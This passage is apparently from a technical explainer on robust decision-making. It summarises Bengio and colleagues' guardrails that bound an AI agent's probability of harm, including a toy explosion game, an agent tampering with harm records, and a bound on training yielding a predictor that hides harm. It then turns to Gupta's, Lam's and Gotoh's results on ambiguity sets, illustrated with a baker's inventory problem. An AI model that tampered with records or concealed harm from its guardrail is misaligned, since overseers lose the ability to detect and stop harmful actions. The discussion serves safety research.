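The guardrails were tested on a game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features increase its average reward. The agent learns about the list by acting and observing noisy rewards. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game, so the actions with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. Each guardrail was tested in 10,000 games of at most 25 steps.

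The main setting of the guardrail for dependent data is its plausibility cutoff. With a cutoff near zero, it included very many theories and rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a cutoff near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and the agent often died. With cutoffs in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail for independent data was about as cautious as the dependent-data guardrail with a low cutoff.

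The theorem gives a 95% guarantee only if the cutoff is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, because there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. Above about 0.001, it guarantees nothing. In the experiment, guardrails with larger cutoffs overestimated the probability of harm much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe actions. When an action's true probability of harm was 50%, a guardrail with a large cutoff usually underestimated it.

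The limit C also applies to each step separately. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 93%. At C = 0.1, the agent often died even when the guardrail used the true probabilities. Keeping the chance of an explosion over all 25 steps below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per step.

Records of harm can also be wrong. One theory may predict when harm occurs, while another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data will not separate them. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a low enough cutoff, both are likely to remain in the plausible set until the recording first fails. If the theory that predicts actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

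### Computing the posterior

Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes its experiments as toy settings in which the Bayesian calculations can be exact. With ten features, there are 1,024 theories, and a computer can easily update their probabilities after every observation. With 100 features, there would be about 10³⁰ theories, and a 95% guarantee would need a cutoff of about 4 × 10⁻³². Having more theories therefore makes the posterior harder to compute and the bound more cautious.

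Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posterior, which would make the calculation fast when the agent has to act. However, they expect the set of plausible theories to be much harder to approximate than the posterior. The network's errors also matter more than they would in an ordinary forecast, because an agent that considers many actions will tend to find ones whose harm the network underestimates. This is another form of the optimiser's curse. They list six open problems, including how to correct the bound for such errors and how to keep it from being far too cautious.

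In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of a trained estimator to a proposed network, the Scientist AI Predictor, that would estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data would distinguish "someone claimed that the bridge is safe" from "the bridge is safe", and the network would have to use all the evidence to estimate whether the second statement is true. Its guardrail would withhold any answer or action that raises the log-odds of harm too much compared with releasing nothing. For example, raising the probability of harm from 1% to 3% increases the log-odds by 1.12.

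This guardrail uses the posterior's average probability of harm rather than the highest probability under any plausible theory. In the three-model example, it would use 11.5% even if the third model were true and the actual probability were 50%. The paper therefore states its safety result relative to the posterior and does not establish whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers.

The result addresses the possibility that training produces a network that systematically hides harm. It has the form

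probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ A · R

When the possible predictors are grouped by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group under random initialisation. A is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were 10⁻¹² and A were 1,000, the bound would be one in a billion.

The inequality follows almost immediately from averaging over the groups, so its value depends on how small A and R are. The 2026 paper argues that R is tiny because the harms it considers would require many coordinated underestimates, and that A is limited because training never rewards the network for the effects of its answers on the world. These arguments are plausible, but they do not quantify A or R for any actual network. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the non-profit that Bengio co-leads,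 calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and says that the paper proposes experiments to test them.

The paper also does not solve how to compute the posterior. It assumes that the network approaches the posterior as training continues, and relies on safety margins and withholding answers while the approximation is poor. The result does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

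LawZero concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which may be right for hidden goals if the assumptions hold. But a predictor can still be wrong when it is honest as Bengio and colleagues define it, meaning that its answers reflect only its prior, model and data. The workshop's Poisson model was honest in this sense, yet its expected loss settled at less than a fifth of the true value.

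## What does the protection cost, and how far can the cost be cut?

A robust method can give a bound that is higher than its guarantee requires, which makes acceptable decisions look too risky. It can also choose a decision with a higher true average loss than another available decision.

Either cost can occur without the other. For example, the baker pays 8 for each loaf short and 3 for each loaf left over, so one more loaf of demand changes the cost by at most 8, however many loaves the baker makes. If demand has no upper limit, a Wasserstein ball of radius 1 therefore adds exactly 8 to the worst-case mean cost of every decision. This raises the bound but doesn't change the best number of loaves, so the baker gives up no average performance.

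### The smallest set that keeps the guarantee

In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gupta (2019) looks for the smallest ambiguity set that still gives a valid Bayesian bound. A parameter vector θ describes the distribution, for example by listing the probabilities of finitely many outcomes. The decision x must satisfy a constraint g(θ, x) ≤ 0, such as a limit on the mean loss. An ambiguity set has posterior feasibility at level δ if every decision that satisfies the constraint for all θ in the set also satisfies it with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

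Gupta considers constraints that are concave in θ. These include limits on the mean loss, which is linear in the outcome probabilities, and limits on CVaR, which is a minimum of linear functions. A closed convex set has posterior feasibility for all such constraints exactly when, for every direction v,

posterior VaR_δ(v · θ) ≤ the largest v · θ in the set

If v lists the loss in each outcome, v · θ is the mean loss. The condition is therefore necessary, meaning that the set's worst-case mean must be at least the posterior VaR.

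The condition is also sufficient. Suppose a decision satisfies a concave constraint for every θ in the set. The values of θ that violate the constraint then form a convex region outside the set, so a flat boundary separates the two. All the violations lie beyond that boundary, where the condition limits the posterior probability to δ.

The usual alternative, a credible region, is larger than necessary for concave constraints, because much of the probability outside the region is also on the safe side of the boundary. For a standard normal posterior in ten dimensions, the 95% credible ball has a radius of 4.28, but a radius of 1.645 satisfies the VaR condition in every direction. The smaller ball contains only about 1.2% of the posterior probability.

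The gain disappears for constraints that are convex in θ, such as a requirement that θ lie within some distance of its estimate. The small ball would certify a distance of 1.645, but the true θ lies farther than that from the estimate with a probability of nearly 99%. Gupta proves that protecting against violations of even one particular convex quadratic constraint requires a set about as large as a credible region.

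### How much larger the usable sets are

With three or more possible outcomes, some samples have no smallest set, meaning one that works and is contained in all the others that work. In large samples, however, the posterior is close to normal, and the smallest set approaches an ellipsoid that extends 1.645 posterior standard deviations in every direction at δ = 0.05. Gupta uses this ellipsoid as a benchmark for two sets that have posterior feasibility at every sample size.

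The chi-square set relies on the general inequality that VaR at δ is at most √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations above the mean. The same multiplier appears in the worst-case CVaR for a known mean and variance. The set requires only the posterior mean and covariance.

The KL set applies to a finite list of outcomes with a Dirichlet posterior, the standard choice for unknown probabilities. It contains every θ for which

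KL(posterior mean ‖ θ) ≤ ln(1/δ)/N

where N is the number of observations plus the prior's weight, expressed as a number of observations. The nominal distribution comes first here, which reverses the order in an ordinary KL ball. A Chernoff bound explains the radius r on the right-hand side. The posterior probability that a mean loss exceeds its worst case over the set is at most e^(−Nr), which equals δ.

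The table compares these sets with standard divergence sets, whose radius is large enough that they contain the true probabilities with probability 1 − δ. Each number is the set's size relative to the large-sample optimum.

| Ambiguity set | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| KL set | 1.49 | 1.30 |
| Chi-square set | 2.65 | 4.28 |
| Standard divergence set, 5 dimensions | 2.02 | 1.67 |
| Standard divergence set, 10 dimensions | 2.60 | 2.07 |
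| Standard divergence set, 20 dimensions | 3.41 | 2.63 |

The standard sets grow with the square root of the dimension, while the other two do not depend on dimension. In large samples, the KL set is exactly as wide as a credible region in two dimensions, so it is narrower in three or more.

The case for the chi-square set is weaker. At δ = 0.05 it is smaller than the standard set in 20 dimensions but not in 5 or 10. At δ = 0.01 it is larger than every standard set in the table, and it would need about 69 dimensions to be smaller. Its inequality has to allow for posteriors with much heavier tails than a normal distribution, and this allowance enlarges the set more as δ falls.

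With little data, the ratios can differ. The learner who started from a uniform prior and saw no severe loss in five draws faces only two outcomes, and in this case a smallest set does exist. At δ = 0.05, it limits the probability of a severe loss to 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the KL set and 0.68 for the chi-square set. The KL set's margin above the posterior mean of 0.14 is therefore about 1.8 times the smallest possible margin.

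### What the smaller sets give up

Posterior feasibility is weaker than a frequentist guarantee. Gupta illustrates the difference with a manager who stocks many similar products and wants to limit the chance of running out. Under a frequentist guarantee, among products with the same true demand distribution but different sales records, at most a fraction δ exceed the limit. Posterior feasibility instead applies to products with the same sales record, and it requires a prior that accurately describes the range of products.

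A frequentist guarantee also has to hold for all permitted decisions at once. If the true θ lies outside a convex set, some linear constraint holds throughout the set but fails at θ. A convex set can therefore protect against violations of all linear constraints at once only if it is a confidence region, meaning that it contains the true θ in at least a fraction 1 − δ of samples.

Posterior feasibility applies to each decision separately. Suppose twenty equally good decisions each fail in a different 5% of the posterior. Each is safe with probability 95%, but exactly one of them will fail. A rule that chooses among them using only the data behind the posterior keeps the guarantee. A rule that also uses a separate data set might select the failing decision too often, and Gupta shows that the guarantee can then fail.

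The difference between the two guarantees matters less in many large-sample problems. Gupta proves that if the best decision is unique, the constraints are linear in θ, and further regularity conditions hold, the robust decision violates a constraint in at most a fraction δ of repeated samples. Like the earlier results on posteriors, this result requires the model family to contain the true distribution.

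Gupta tested the sets on portfolios of 12 industry indices, maximising the mean return subject to a 3% limit on CVaR, with α and δ both set to 0.1. The true distribution consisted of 72 equally likely monthly returns, and each experiment used 1,000 simulated samples. Portfolios based on the empirical distribution exceeded the limit about half the time, even in large samples. Those based on confidence regions kept CVaR below 3%, but lost much of the return and sometimes held no investments. Those based on the KL and chi-square sets met the limit about 90% of the time or more, with returns reasonably close to those of the empirical portfolios.

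The choice of prior mattered less than one might expect. Gupta tested a prior concentrated on one of the 72 outcomes. With 300 observations, the KL portfolio met the limit at least 90% of the time as long as the prior had less weight than about 174 observations.

A test on actual returns from March 1998 to December 2014 was consistent with the simulations. With a CVaR limit of 6%, the empirical portfolio earned 0.52% a month and had a CVaR of 8.72%. The KL portfolio earned 0.41% with a CVaR of 5.95%, and the chi-square portfolio 0.40% with a CVaR of 4.93%. Portfolios based on confidence regions often held no investments and lost a little on average. The test covers a single history, though, and the worst tenth of that history contains only about 20 months.

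### The least conservative bound for a given decay rate

*From Data to Decisions* arrives at a KL set with the same direction, but without a prior. It considers a finite list of outcomes and requires the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as e^(−rn), whatever the true distribution. Writing P̂ for the empirical distribution, the best bound is

the largest E_P[ ℓ(x, Z) ] over all P with KL(P̂‖P) ≤ r

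Any other method that meets the requirement, and whose bound varies continuously with the observed frequencies, gives a bound at least this high for every data set. This holds even for methods that do not use ambiguity sets.

The proof uses Sanov's theorem, by which n draws from P produce frequencies close to P̂ with a probability of roughly e^(−n·KL(P̂‖P)). Disappointment can occur only if the true distribution lies outside the ball, so its probability falls exponentially in n at a rate of at least r. Suppose another method gives a smaller bound than the ball does for some P̂. Then some distribution P inside the ball has a mean loss above that smaller bound. Under P, disappointment occurs whenever the sample resembles P̂, and the probability of such a sample falls more slowly than e^(−rn).

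The order of the arguments in the KL divergence is essential, because an ordinary KL ball puts no probability on losses missing from the data. Suppose the loss is 10 with probability 1% and zero otherwise. A sample of n misses the loss of 10 with probability about e^(−0.01n). When that happens, the ordinary ball gives a bound of zero, so its disappointment cannot fall as fast as e^(−0.05n). As before, the reversed ball with r = 0.05 can put 4.9% on the missing loss, which is more than its true probability.

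This optimality applies to a very demanding requirement. The radius r stays fixed as data accumulate, so the margin never shrinks to zero but stays at roughly √(2r) standard deviations of the loss. If a sample contains the ten losses in equal proportions and no loss can exceed 10, the bound at r = 0.05 is 4.08 at every sample size, compared with a true mean of 3.

For a finite sample, the failure probability is provably at most (n + 1)^d · e^(−rn), where d is the number of possible outcomes. The ten losses take seven distinct values, so d = 7, and with r = 0.05 this bound falls below 5% only after about 1,030 observations. At that sample size, a margin of 0.16 would be enough for a single decision at δ = 0.05, but the KL set adds 1.08. A user who only needs a fixed failure probability can shrink the radius in proportion to 1/n, as Gupta's KL set does.

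### The frontier between mean loss and sensitivity

Smaller sets reduce the excess in the bound, but even a valid and tight bound can lead to a decision with a higher average loss. Gotoh and colleagues argue that users should weigh this increase against the gain in robustness, as measured by worst-case sensitivity. Over a small ball, the worst-case mean is roughly the nominal mean plus a multiple of this sensitivity, so as r grows from zero, the robust decisions trace a curve close to the best available trade-off between nominal mean and sensitivity.

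For a KL ball, the sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss. With the baker's costs of 8 and 3 and exponential demand with mean 20, the trade-off is:

| Loaves | Mean cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 26 (lowest mean cost) | 78.0 | 99.2 |
| 28 | 78.3 | 94.4 |
| 30 | 79.1 | 89.8 |
| 35 | 83.2 | 79.6 |
| 40 | 89.8 | 71.4 |

Going from 26 to 30 loaves reduces the standard deviation by 9% and raises the mean cost by only 1.5%. Going from 35 to 40 reduces the standard deviation by a further 10% but raises the mean cost by 8%. The first steps add little to the mean cost because it is flat near its minimum, where a small change in the number of loaves has only a second-order effect. The standard deviation has no minimum there, so it starts to fall immediately.

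Gotoh and colleagues recommend choosing the radius from this curve. They object to basing it on a 95% confidence level because that level is unrelated to the loss function or the data, and they cite examples where doing so led to high mean costs. A baker using the curve might stop at 30 loaves, which corresponds to a χ² ball with r of about 0.03.

The curve can also show that robustness greatly reduces expected performance at every radius. Gotoh and colleagues then suggest changing the problem itself. In their inventory example, return contracts improve the trade-off by reducing the sensitivity.

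The curve describes the nominal distribution. If that distribution misrepresents the tail, both the mean cost and the sensitivity can be wrong.

### Why robustness does not improve the average in large samples

Lam (2021) proves in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* that, for smooth problems with large samples, a robust decision cannot have a meaningfully lower true average loss than the decision that minimises average loss over the data. The proof assumes that the data are independent draws from the true distribution, that the number of decision variables stays fixed as the sample size n grows, and that the decision responds smoothly to both the data and the radius.

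Lam measures a decision by its optimality gap, which is its true risk minus the lowest achievable risk. With one decision variable and curvature h at the optimum x*,

gap ≈ (h/2) · (chosen decision − x*)²

The decision that minimises average loss over the data misses x* by a random error Y/√n, where Y is approximately normal with mean zero. Robustness adds a shift b, so the gap becomes

(h/2) · Y²/n + (h/2) · b² + h · b · Y/√n

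The first term is the gap without robustness. The second is never negative. Because Y and −Y are equally likely, the third averages to zero for any given size of Y and only adds variability.

If b shrinks faster than 1/√n, the extra terms are negligible and the robust and ordinary decisions are equally good to leading order. If b shrinks more slowly, the robust decision has a gap of a larger order. If b shrinks at exactly the rate 1/√n, the robust decision's gap is both larger on average and more variable, so anyone who wants a small gap and dislikes variability would choose the ordinary decision. Formally, this is second-order stochastic dominance, which means that in the limit, the expected value of every increasing convex function of n times the gap is no higher for the ordinary decision than for the robust one.

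The empirical-likelihood radius belongs to the last case, because for a KL ball the shift is proportional to √r. With this radius, a thousand observations and δ = 0.05, the baker produces about 0.86 more loaves than with the ordinary method. The average gap rises by about 70%, from 0.080 to 0.136, though both are tiny compared with a mean cost of 78. In return, the standard deviation of the cost falls by about 2.

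Lam obtains the same result for Wasserstein balls and for penalties added to a fitted or Bayesian model. Minimising the posterior mean loss performs as well, to leading order, as using a standard estimate of the parameters, and adding a penalty that depends on the decision improves neither. Lam compares only methods that use the same model, so the result does not rule out an advantage from knowing the right model family.

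Lam reconciles the theorem with a well-known result about ridge regression, that a suitable penalty on large coefficients always reduces the average error. This reduction is of order 1/n², while the gap is of order 1/n. The penalty also adds variability that is larger than the reduction. Gotoh and colleagues likewise expect any improvement in the out-of-sample mean to be small, which is one reason they also judge robust decisions by their sensitivity.

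An upper bound is still necessary. Lam distinguishes the quality of a decision from the reliability of its estimated risk, and accepts that a reliable upper estimate can be valuable when the stakes are high. The bound and the decision can come from different calculations. In the baker's case, the worst-case mean of the ordinary decision is only about 0.06 higher than that of the robust decision, while the margin in both bounds is about 5.2. The baker can therefore make the ordinary number of loaves and still report a robust bound on the cost.

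### Users who care about the tail

A decision-maker who fears large losses may accept a higher mean loss in return for a smaller spread. Lam's answer is to include that preference in the objective, and the theorem covers objectives other than the mean, including CVaR. If the problem is smooth and the sample is large, a decision-maker who wants a low CVaR should minimise the CVaR over the data, and adding an ambiguity set will not improve the true CVaR. The sample must include many observations in the tail, so the theorem may be of little use when the CVaR estimate rests on only a few losses.

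Lam also argues that the variance of individual losses matters little if the decision will be used many times. Over a thousand independent days, the standard deviation of the baker's average cost is 3.1 with 26 loaves and 2.8 with 30. That 0.3 reduction is hard to justify when the mean cost rises by 1.1. For a single day, the standard deviation falls from 99.2 to 89.8, and a cautious baker could reasonably prefer 30 loaves.

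### Small samples and problems that are not smooth

When there are few observations, the leading terms in Lam's argument may not dominate, and there is no general ranking of the methods. Lam cites inventory problems in which specially designed decision rules outperform the ordinary method for every parameter value and sample size. But in the newsvendor experiments with 20 observations, the best version of Bayesian-DRO mainly reduced the variance, while the mean cost was about the same or slightly higher.

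High-dimensional problems are another exception. If only a few of many possible predictors matter, a penalty such as the LASSO penalty can improve the estimates considerably, and some Wasserstein methods are equivalent to such penalties. Lam also mentions that when solving many related problems together, pulling the separate solutions towards a common value can help.

The theorem does not apply to a choice between a few distinct options either, because a small change in the data can switch the decision. Suppose one option always has a loss of 0 and the other has a mean loss of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 observations, the ordinary method picks the worse option about 16% of the time. A robust method that adds 1.645 standard errors to each estimate picks it 0.4% of the time.

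However, if the risky option has a mean of −0.1 and is therefore better, the robust method wrongly rejects it 74% of the time, compared with 16% for the ordinary method. Robustness improves the average here only when the less variable option is also the better one. Lam cites results by Duchi and Namkoong in which a χ² ball makes the gap shrink at a rate of 1/n instead of 1/√n, but only in certain examples.

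### Shifted data

Lam's theorem does not cover a change in the distribution after training. If the distribution does change, more data from the old one may not bring the ordinary method's gap to zero.

Suppose the baker has learned from a very long record that demand is exponential with mean 20. The ordinary decision is 26 loaves, and a moderately robust one is 30. Their mean costs depend on what demand does next:

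| Mean demand after training | 26 loaves | 30 loaves |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 15 | 62.2 | 67.3 |
| Stays at 20 | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| Rises to 30 | 126.7 | 121.4 |

The robust decision, 30 loaves, costs less when demand rises, which is also when costs are highest. It costs more when demand falls or stays the same, and it has no advantage on average if a fall is as likely as a rise. If demand cannot fall, the robust decision has the lower average cost once the probability of a rise exceeds about 18%.
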